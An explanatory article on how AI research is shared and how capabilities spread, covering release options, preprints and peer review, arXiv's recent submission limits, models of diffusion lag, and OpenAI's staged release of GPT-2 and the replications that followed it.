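# Preprints, peer review and staged release in AI research, and how they affect the spread of capabilities

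## How AI research is shared and how capabilities spread

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long shared their papers, code, datasets and often the finished system. Sharing lets other people check results and build on them, but it also gives the ability to people the first developer did not choose. Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or use an AI system from its first developer to others. A publication norm is a habit or rule about what researchers make public, when, and to whom. Some norms speed diffusion, while others are meant to slow it. A developer may restrict what it publishes because it fears misuse or wants to protect a commercial lead, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

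AI research is less open in practice than its norms suggest. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) described strong norms of free sharing, but noted that few laboratories always publish a system others can run, and that many papers lack the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication. Partial release was already common, mostly for practical and commercial reasons, before anyone proposed it as a safety measure.

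### The parts of a release

Current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, developers feed the model example data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A finished project produces several things, and the developer can release any of them without the rest.

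| Part | What a recipient can do with it | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The idea, usually in a paper | Learn that a method works and try to rebuild it | Details, data, computing power, skilled staff |
| Implementation details (design choices and training settings) | Rebuild the model with fewer failed attempts | Data, computing power, skilled staff |
| Code | Inspect, repeat or change the training procedure | Data, computing power, any private software the code relies on |
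| Training data | Train another model, or search the data for bias and private material | A method and computing power |
| Weights | Run the model, alter it, remove its safeguards | Hardware that can run it |
| Hosted access (use of the model on the developer's computers) | Send requests and use the answers | The developer's continuing permission |

The main difference between releasing a model's weights and offering hosted access is who keeps control. With hosted access, the developer can watch for abuse, correct faults for every user at once, and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that websites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. It also distinguishes open-weight models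 from open-source ones. "Open-source" implies that code, data and documentation are public too, under terms that let anyone use and modify them, although people still dispute exactly which parts the term requires.

What to release is only one of the choices. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, drew up a list under three headings:

- **Content.** A system that runs as it stands, a system that others can modify, source code, training data, trained models, a paper with more or less detail, or ideas about harmful uses.
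- **Timing.** At once; on a set date that leaves time for countermeasures; after periodic reassessment, say every two months; after an outside event, such as another group's replication; or in stages of increasing power.
- **Distribution.** To everyone; to people who ask and pass a case-by-case check; to people or organisations with an audited safety level; or within research groups that already trust one another.

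A developer can release a model's paper, data and weights on different terms, for example by publishing the full paper at once, sending the data only to approved applicants, and withholding the weights until a rival releases a similar model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places generative systems from 2018 to 2022, which produce text, images or other content, on a six-level scale from closed to open. At the first level, fully closed, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. The second level is gradual or staged release. The third is access through a web page or app, and the fourth is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. At the fifth level users can download the weights, and at the sixth every component is public, including the training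 data. More open releases make outside audit and research easier but also make misuse harder to control.

The step from API access to download is larger than it looks on the line, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model after releasing it for download. Staged release is also an awkward fit as a level, since it is a schedule for moving between levels. It fits better under Ovadya and Whittlestone's separate heading for timing.

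A publicly released model can still be too expensive for many people to run on their own hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised chips, even in a reduced-precision form that saves memory. The chips cost about $200,000, not including servers and electricity. Renting computers by the hour is often more realistic, though it still takes money and some skill.

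### Preprints, peer review and open experimentation

A preprint is a paper that researchers make public before or without peer review by uploading it to a server such as arXiv, where anyone can read it for free. Preprints affect the spread of capabilities mainly through timing, since competitors can read about a method months before a journal would have published it. How much readers gain depends on their budgets. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits preprints and open-source software with widening access to machine-learning research, but describes a "compute divide" that has opened since, as most universities can no longer afford frontier experiments.

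Peer review is the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it. Reviewers check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the result is new. Checking for harm is a separate task, since a sound paper can still describe something dangerous. Peer review delays the spread of capabilities only if authors keep the paper private while they wait, which the practice of posting preprints makes unnecessary. It can also increase what becomes public. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that many leading conferences were starting to require code and data along with the paper.

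Open experimentation means running and publishing experiments on shared code, data and weights. One group posts a dataset, a second trains a model on it, and a third adapts that model and publishes the method. The Pile, a text collection of about 1.3 terabytes from the research collective EleutherAI, fed into many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, calls the result a "diffusion cascade", in which datasets, software tools, smaller models and published methods spread first and make it easier to build the large model that its developer kept closed. Most of this sharing continues if a developer withholds only the weights.

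### The routes by which capabilities spread

Publication norms directly govern the publishing of papers and the release of weights, because the developer decides whether to do either. A paper gives recipients instructions for building a capability, which saves them thinking and failed attempts, but they still have to pay for training. Releasing the weights gives them the capability itself and saves them the whole cost of training.

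Replication means rebuilding a result or a model from what is publicly known about it. Publication norms only partly limit it. If the developer leaves out the implementation details, others must find them by trial and error, which takes time and computing power. But they know from the announcement alone that the goal is achievable. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the risky form of this an attention hazard, where a result can direct people towards a harmful use they had not considered, even if it contains no instructions. Two groups may also reach the same idea independently, and a norm that binds only one of them cannot prevent that.

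Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Hosted access is sufficient if it provides enough of the teacher's answers, because the student's developer does not need a paper or the weights. Rules about papers therefore do not affect distillation. Terms of use, request limits and account monitoring may affect it, and so does the earlier decision to offer access at all.

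Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which approaches failed and how to keep a long training run from collapsing. Rethink Priorities judged expertise to be the second-largest barrier to building large language models, after computing power, which suggests that this route matters, although it is hard to measure. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers named a culture of boasting and insiders who leak milestones among the pressures that spread capabilities. Employment contracts and company discipline affect these routes far more than publication norms do.

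Theft and leaks spread a model's weights without its owner's consent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but thought current security might not stop the most capable attackers. According to Solaiman, the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. Only security protects against theft and leaks, and a strict publication norm may make the weights more tempting to steal.

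Capabilities spread more easily by all these routes because training gets cheaper every year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of this trend. A fixed level of performance costs less, so more groups can afford it (the "access effect"), and a fixed budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead (the "performance effect"). As an example of the access effect, they report that training a program to sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

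Publication norms have some influence even on this trend. The performance per dollar of AI chips doubled roughly every two years, a fourfold saving over four years. Better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months, a saving of about fortyfold over the same period. Chips improve regardless of what AI researchers publish, but better algorithms help everyone only if their inventors share them, and Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to keep some to themselves.

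### Diffusion lag

Diffusion lag is the time between when one developer first demonstrates a capability and when it becomes available to a specified second group. The length of the lag depends largely on which group is specified.

Suppose a company demonstrates a model in January that finds flaws in other people's software. It publishes an outline of the method but doesn't release the model. A rival laboratory with its own chips and engineers has an equivalent by July. A university group that needs weights to study gets them the following April, when a third developer releases an open-weight model of the same quality. An amateur with one home computer has to wait until July of the year after that, when somebody distils the open-weight model into a much smaller one. The lag is six months for the rival laboratory, fifteen for the university group and thirty for the amateur.

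If the company instead put its weights online in January, the rival's lag would disappear, and the university's would shrink to the time it takes to find the hardware. The amateur would still have to wait for the small version, but work on it could begin immediately.

Measurements of how long a capability takes to spread can mislead in two ways. First, "available" may mean that people have the weights or only that they can use the model. If the rival had sold hosted access in July, the amateur could have used the capability two years before being able to run it at home. Second, the measurement starts when the capability is first shown, so it leaves out any months of secret use inside a company, which may become longer. Of the 20 interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of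 AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. Published measurements usually compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), for example, reports a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

Closing one route may achieve little if others stay open. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) gives each route a rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a group obtains an adequate substitute that way. If the routes are independent and the rates constant, the expected lag is one divided by the sum of the rates. Say the rival laboratory has a rate of 1 per year for replication, 0.5 for hiring the company's staff and 0.5 for distillation. The rates sum to 2, so the expected lag is six months. If the company halves the replication rate by withholding its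 method, the sum falls to 1.5 and the lag rises to eight months. For a group with only one route, halving the rate would double the lag. Independence is a strong assumption, since a single leak or a rival's release can serve every group on the same day.

### Rivals, misusers and defenders

People who argue over whether secrecy works often have different groups in mind. A norm of secrecy may slow rival developers, people who would misuse the research, or people who defend against misuse, and a norm that slows one group may not slow the others.

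Rivals are the best equipped to get around a restriction, and a company has the most commercial reason to hold them back. Openness among rivals also changes the race between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a theoretical paper from November 2026, models a case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that laboratories have no reason to race if they all publish all their research immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, because each finding reaches all of them together, and each of N laboratories has a 1/N chance of the prize. The result holds only under that condition, and once laboratories may keep some research private, they have a reason to race again. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "defector problem" for the reverse case, in which most groups agree to hold research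 back and one that breaks the agreement gains an edge.

The people who might misuse AI are a more mixed group. Commey separates sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunists, who act mainly because a tool is easy to get. Sophisticated adversaries can steal, distil or buy a substitute, but opportunists mostly cannot, so restriction affects them most. Ovadya and Whittlestone say that a finished program empowers people with almost no technical ability, while code or a trained model helps those who have some. They also describe an "access ratchet", in which access rarely shrinks again once a harmful use has become easy and profitable. A delay is therefore most useful early on, before anyone has turned the research into a convenient product.

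Defenders include maintainers of small software projects, hospital security staff and others who may lack the money or contacts to obtain a restricted model. Commey's central result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders if, and only if, those adversaries find substitutes faster. In the paper's illustrative settings, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After a year of restriction, about 39% of sophisticated adversaries would still lack a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders and nearly all opportunists. These figures are assumed, not measured, and they do not settle whether to release a model, because the harm done by one opportunist and the benefit of one defender's repair may differ in size. People have long disagreed about whether publication helps attackers or defenders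 more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned against assuming that AI follows the pattern of software security, where disclosure often favours defence.

Giving selected defenders early access to the model is one way to slow attackers without slowing every defender. Commey's condition is demanding, since early access gives a head start only if those defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release.

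## Preprints on arXiv and the limits added in 2025 and 2026

Most AI researchers post their preprints on arXiv. Physicists started the site in 1991, and mathematics and computer science followed gradually (Lemire, 2026, *Research paper overload*). In January 2026 it held nearly 3 million papers and received about 24,000 new submissions in an average month, according to Physics Today. Since October 2025, arXiv has introduced four limits on what researchers can post, all in response to a large number of weak papers, many of them written with AI.

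### How a paper reaches the site

Before a paper appears on arXiv, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field checks that it belongs in its category, meets basic scholarly standards and contains original research. Moderators do not check whether the results are right, and they give authors no feedback. arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper include plagiarism, careless preparation and lack of novelty. Potential for misuse is not on the list, although arXiv reserves the right to decline any paper.

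Newcomers also need an endorsement from an established author in the same field. arXiv asks endorsers to know the person or look at the paper, and to confirm that it suits the subject area, but does not ask them to verify the work.

Under arXiv's timetable, *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives by 2 p.m. US Eastern time on a Tuesday goes public at 8 p.m. the same day. Outside holidays, the longest scheduled wait is a little over three days, for a paper that just misses the Thursday or Friday cut-off. Moderators can hold a paper for longer. Once a paper is public, arXiv considers requests to remove it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it.

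### Why computing researchers post early

Computing relies on conferences more than on journals. The best-known conferences reject most submissions and favor papers that are first to report a result. Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction about how these conditions affect the posting of preprints (*Everyone Else Does It*, 2025). Nine said posting preprints was the norm in their community. Five posted every paper they wrote, and two had never posted any.

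The reasons they gave had more to do with competition than with a belief in openness. A rival may publish the same idea while a paper is under review, and a preprint's public date proves who had it first. Posting a preprint also makes a paper visible among thousands of others and lets it collect citations early, which helps with job applications and promotion. Some participants saw preprints as a way around a review system they considered flawed.

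Attitudes to preprints differ in other disciplines. One interviewee's former adviser in biotechnology would not let her post her master's thesis, and another's adviser, who had a background in chemistry, saw little value in preprints. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes the same disagreement where computer scientists work with philosophers and social scientists. It also gives an example of a widely cited unreviewed paper, a preprint from Microsoft researchers about the language model GPT-4 that was posted in spring 2023 and had 1,183 citations by January 2024.

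Zhou and colleagues conducted fifteen interviews, seven of them with PhD students, which is enough to explain a habit but too few to measure how common it is. They also cite an estimate that about 77% of computer science preprints on arXiv later appear in a peer-reviewed venue, so most authors still go through review eventually.

### The transformer and BERT

Researchers at Google posted the transformer and BERT papers to arXiv months before conferences accepted them. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Devlin and colleagues then used the design in BERT (2018), a model that learns about language by predicting missing words.

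Other companies soon built on both. OpenAI used the transformer for its first GPT model, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Microsoft trained BERT's weights further on several tasks at once to make MT-DNN, which beat BERT on a standard set of language tests.

| | Transformer | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Posted on arXiv | 12 June 2017 | 11 October 2018 |
| Accepted by a conference | Early September 2017 | Late February 2019 |
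| First major reuse by another company | 11 June 2018 (OpenAI's first GPT) | 31 January 2019 (Microsoft's MT-DNN) |
| From posting to acceptance | About 12 weeks | About 19 weeks |
| From posting to reuse | 52 weeks | 16 weeks |

Microsoft published its improvement on BERT about three weeks before the conference accepted BERT itself. It could not have done so if Google had kept the work private until acceptance instead of posting a preprint. Google's release of BERT's code and weights at the start of November 2018 also helped, because Microsoft did not have to repeat the expensive first stage of training.

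The transformer is a weaker example because OpenAI published its model nine months after the conference accepted the transformer paper. Early posting gave OpenAI a head start of at most 12 weeks, and building on the idea took longer than peer review did.

These are two of the most successful papers in the field, and most preprints lead to nothing comparable. Which reuse counts as the "first major reuse" is also a matter of judgement. A Korean team posted BioBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, about a week before Microsoft's paper, and counting BioBERT instead would shorten the interval slightly.

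### A rule that did limit posting

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language and computing, restricted preprints for six years. Its reviewers are not supposed to know whose paper they are reading, and a preprint with names on it makes that easy to find out. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a third of reviewers at two computing conferences admitted searching online for papers assigned to them.

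From 2018, ACL's *Submission, Review and Citation Policy* set an "anonymity period", which ran from one month before the submission deadline until the authors heard the decision. Conferences would reject a paper if its authors posted or updated a version under their own names during that time. Authors could post before the period began, though ACL encouraged them to wait. They could also post an anonymous version at any time on the few platforms that allowed it.

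The rule therefore hid authors' names without stopping them from publishing their methods. Google submitted BERT to an ACL conference with a deadline of 10 December 2018, so the paper's anonymity period began on 10 November. Google had posted the paper a month before that and released the weights about a week before it, so the rule delayed neither. It may have led some authors to post sooner, since those who missed the start of the period had to wait months. ACL foresaw one version of this problem and banned updates so that nobody could post a placeholder to claim an idea and fill in the substance later.

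The rule did delay other authors' preprints. One language researcher interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said that people in the field used to post after acceptance and began posting earlier once ACL dropped the restriction.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether early posting gives authors an unfair advantage, using 10,297 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes both its rejections and its acceptances public. They paired each of the 1,486 papers that had appeared on arXiv before the review deadline with a similar paper that had not, matching on 18 features such as topic, length and the authors' citation counts.

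Matching cannot capture a paper's quality, and good papers may be more likely to be posted early and to be accepted. To correct for this, the team used later citations as a measure of quality. Suppose that papers posted early are accepted 8 percentage points more often than the papers they are matched with, and are 5 points more likely to become highly cited. The team would then attribute 5 of the 8 points to quality and the other 3 to early posting.

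They ran the analysis in nine versions, varying how many citations counted as "high" and over how many years. The estimated effect on acceptance was below 4% in seven of them, and in four it was not statistically significant. Well-known authors and highly ranked institutions gained no more than others. The method assumes that posting early does not itself bring a paper more citations. If it does, the correction subtracts too much, and the true advantage is larger than the estimate.

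Under a policy it adopted on 12 January 2024, ACL required no anonymity period for papers submitted to its annual conference that February. Submissions must still be anonymous, but authors may post and discuss their work elsewhere under their own names.

In *The Double Bind*, Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026) studied what happened next, using 47,000 publications and 1,900 peer reviews. By 2025, researchers at elite institutions posted preprints more often than others (52% against 36%). Reviewers who knew who the authors were gave higher scores, by 0.43 of a standard deviation, to papers from elite institutions but not to papers from other institutions. This is less reassuring than the ICLR result, but Elazar and colleagues estimated the average effect of posting on acceptance, while Pranav and colleagues looked at reviews by people who knew the authors' identity, which many reviewers never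 learn. Pranav and colleagues still found the anonymity period largely ineffective, and researchers from under-represented groups told them that low visibility and poor reviews were bigger problems.

### How long could a stricter rule delay a result?

ACL's old rule had exceptions, but a conference could in principle forbid all posting before acceptance. For its 2024 annual conference, ACL planned a submission deadline of 15 February and decisions on 15 May. With those dates, a full ban would delay posting by 90 days for a paper finished on deadline day and accepted at the first attempt. If the ban also covered the month before the deadline, as ACL's anonymity period did, a paper ready in mid-January would wait 121 days.

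If a paper were rejected, a second round of the same length would bring the total wait to 180 days, plus any gap before the next deadline. The ban would delay weak or unlucky papers the most, while the strongest results would usually come out after one round. It would also add to the pressure on conference reviewers, who already have more papers than they can handle.

Three months is a meaningful delay compared with the lag of four to seven months that Semafor reported for cyber capabilities. But a ban on posting would delay only what others learn from the paper. A company could still sell hosted access to a model or release its weights in the meantime, and a conference can punish only authors who want it to accept their work.

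### The four new limits

On 31 October 2025, arXiv introduced the first limit in a notice, *Attention Authors* (2025). Under the notice, arXiv considers computer science survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. A survey article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of its existing rules. Ordinary research papers still need no peer review.

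arXiv tightened its endorsement rules on 21 January 2026. A university email address had been enough for many first-time authors, but they now need an established author to vouch for them. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the main aim was to discourage unskilled people from submitting poor work.

In May, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if they submitted AI output they had not checked. A ban requires indisputable evidence, such as references to papers that do not exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to insert the real numbers. According to CERN Courier (2026), some suspended authors will then have to make submissions, typically three, that have already passed peer review before arXiv treats them normally again. Authors may still use AI if they disclose it. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting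 AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts supported the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

The broadest limit took effect on 1 October 2026. Each person may now submit two papers per calendar month and have no more than three under consideration at once, in every field. Kat Boboris of arXiv called this a stopgap while the organisation improves its moderation tools. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gave the figures behind it:

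| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions to arXiv took eight years to double and then only two years to double again. The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators. Submissions grew fastest in cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, where they rose more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026). Gault (2026) gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled.

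The cap did not bring the total down in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and the total might have been higher without it. But at most two papers each, 42,152 submissions require at least 21,076 submitters, so a few prolific people cannot account for most of the volume.

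### Objections to the cap, and arXiv's reply

Prachee Avasthi, a biologist who campaigns for open science, objects that arXiv has tied the pace of publication to how much its volunteers can read. She argues that researchers who use AI well, who can now get from a question to a result in days, will reach the limit first. Rejected papers count towards the limit of two a month, so a moderator's doubtful decision can use up half an author's monthly allowance. She adds that the limit would affect a laboratory that finishes three papers together after two years of work, or a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis.

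Avasthi also complains that the cap counts only the person who submits the paper, so a business that mass-produces papers can evade the cap by rotating the names it uses. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large research collaborations to do the same. Avasthi would prefer automated checks, for instance on whether a paper's statistics match its data, and faster processing for authors who attach their data and code.

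Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap as a matter of fairness. In a statement reported by Gault, he said a fairly small group of authors submits many poor papers and takes up much of the moderators' time, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Avasthi replies that if a small group is the problem, arXiv should restrict that group.

Her point about aim is strong, but better tools could not replace the cap right away. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that such tools are hard to test and deploy because AI changes so quickly that each one is soon out of date. arXiv could introduce the cap immediately because it requires no judgement about individual papers, but it treats careful and careless authors alike.

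### Effect on the spread of capabilities

arXiv designed these limits to control volume and quality, and none of them requires anyone to ask whether a result is dangerous. A clear, original paper that explains how to build a harmful system could meet all four, while a harmless but dull survey would fail the first.

These limits would also do little to slow a leading laboratory. An author with a third paper ready in October can wait until 1 November or ask a co-author to submit it. The endorsement requirement doesn't hinder people who already have colleagues on arXiv. The survey rule has more effect, because surveys help newcomers learn a field and peer review can keep a survey off the site for months. But the methods a survey gathers are already public in other papers.

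The large number of submissions may slow the spread of capabilities more than arXiv's rules do. It delays good papers in the moderation queue and makes useful results harder to find once they are posted. If the cap shortens the queue, sound papers will reach readers sooner, including any that describe risky capabilities.

Researchers can also publish without arXiv. arXiv itself notes that people who fail to get an endorsement can put their papers on their own websites. Companies have long done so by choice. OpenAI released the paper on its first GPT model on its own website in June 2018, without arXiv or a conference, and it became one of the most influential papers in the field. A large company has an audience wherever it posts, and its decision to publish a method or keep it secret matters far more than arXiv's rules. The limits most affect students and independent researchers, whose work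 few people would find anywhere else.

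## The staged release of GPT-2

Eight months after putting its first GPT model on its website, OpenAI announced a more capable successor, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. It released four versions between February and November 2019, from smallest to largest, and studied the risks along the way. Other groups built comparable models before OpenAI had finished, and two students put theirs online.

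GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. It can continue any passage a user gives it by adding that word and predicting again. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. In a well-known sample, GPT-2 turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a nine-paragraph news story that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. Good results usually took a few attempts.

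### What OpenAI released, and when

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Released with it |
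|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper; code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions; part of the training data; a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | First report on the risks; a draft agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report |

The number of parameters, or weights, is a measure of a model's size. OpenAI first reported that the three smaller GPT-2 models had 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised these figures.

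The phrase "staged release" first appeared in May. In February, OpenAI had described withholding the full model as an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from software security, and had promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. Readers could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI would never release the model.

OpenAI had several motives for the staged release. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a dissertation that draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, OpenAI staff grew more worried about misuse as the model improved, and one of them used it to invent news about Brexit. They also wanted to set an example while the stakes were low, so that the field would have better habits when more dangerous models arrived. And they wanted to act before Google, whose researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the possible uses of a similar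 model in January 2019. OpenAI expected Google to publish in the usual way.

From May, OpenAI also gave selected outside researchers access to the larger versions. The four partners it named were Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The standard agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

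### The tests between releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners studied. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In a first experiment, each of the three largest versions continued a New York Times article 20 times, and readers saw only the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found stories from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, about as often as real Times articles.

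A second experiment removed the human selection. OpenAI gave each version the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship and generated 300 stories from it, and a script removed stray advertisements. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated its believability, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

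The last increase, of 0.19, was not statistically significant, and OpenAI cited it in November as a reason to release the largest model. This is weak support because Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers, and the largest version more often produced a very convincing story (19 of its 200 readers gave full marks, against 14 for the next size down). A developer that compares each version only with the one before it may also approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The scores are also rough, because the surveys used one news event and covered the versions one after another.

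GPT-2's text became harder to detect automatically as the model grew. OpenAI's first detector, based on words and word pairs, distinguished human from machine text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. The detector it released in November reached about 95% on long passages from the largest version, but accuracy depended on the word-selection setting used to generate the text. Some detectors trained on text from one setting did no better than chance on text from another.

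Even 95% accuracy is too low for removing posts automatically. Suppose 100 of a website's 10,000 posts are machine-written and the rest are human, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flags 495 human ones, so about five in six flags are mistakes. OpenAI said platforms would need to combine detection with human judgement and metadata, such as how fast an account posts.

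To test a specific misuse, the Middlebury team trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing, each from a different ideology, and generated about 50 texts from each resulting model. The texts used the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology. The extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. However, the detector hardly ever mislabelled human writing, so even a few flagged texts from one account would give an investigator grounds for suspicion.

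OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but this talk had declined by mid-May and there was no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that forum monitoring would miss a state agency or a careful criminal group, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with models like GPT-2.

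OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing the full model on 5 November. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, the model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the previous release, and the weights would help people working on detecting generated text. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release. A senior staff member told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision.

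### Who built their own

OpenAI's paper described a familiar design, and the training text came from public web pages, so the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-2 was computing power. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000 for one training run and quotes an estimate of $250,000 from researchers at the software company Salesforce. Several of the people who tried paid nothing, because Google gave them free time on its own AI chips. Google was competing with the chip maker NVIDIA, and published work that ran on Google's chips helped advertise them.

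The first model closely resembling GPT-2 appeared in late May, after about two months' work. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built the model, Grover, to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They published the training code, the smaller models and all the detectors. They sent the largest generator to researchers who asked for it by email, after searching the web for each person's name, and released it to everyone in September.

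In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 model and would publish his version unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of free computing on it. Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, described the possible misuses to him but did not persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then argued that GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless but that the field needed a habit of letting cautious developers take their time. Leahy agreed and kept the model private. It was also much weaker than he had believed. His *Addendum* lists several mistakes he made in evaluating it, including letting test material mix with the training data.

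Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues said they wanted others to be able to build on it, and argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if such models were hard to replicate. Because OpenAI had withheld its data, they needed their own text collection, from which they removed very short documents, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*. They then trained ten models with small variations, and the first performed best. On next-word prediction tests, it generally scored slightly below OpenAI's largest version and above the second largest.

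The students used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it, and that a patient person could train one such model for under $10,000 in a little over a month. This estimate assumes that the person gets it right the first time. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that neither student had a background in language modelling, and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Some of those groups also chose a staged release.

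In September, Salesforce released CTRL, which was slightly larger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen style or topic. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, and CTRL and Grover removed much of that difficulty within months.

Other companies held back. Hugging Face, which is committed to open-source AI, and the Israeli company AI21 each waited for OpenAI before releasing a larger model, although AI21 thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. NVIDIA published the code for a model of 8.3 billion parameters but not the weights. Shevlane suggests that companies found restraint easier than universities did because they have managers who can stop a release and public relations staff who worry about its reception.

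### The dispute over OpenAI's decision

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. It had briefed journalists before other scientists could examine the model, and some people joked that it should rename itself "ClosedAI". GPT-2 was also only a modest advance by some measures. It improved the record on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text from 18.3 to 17.5 (lower is better), and one researcher asked sarcastically whether this was what made it dangerous. But a small gain on such a test can accompany a large change in a model's abilities, and GPT-2's long, coherent passages surprised many people who had seen earlier systems.

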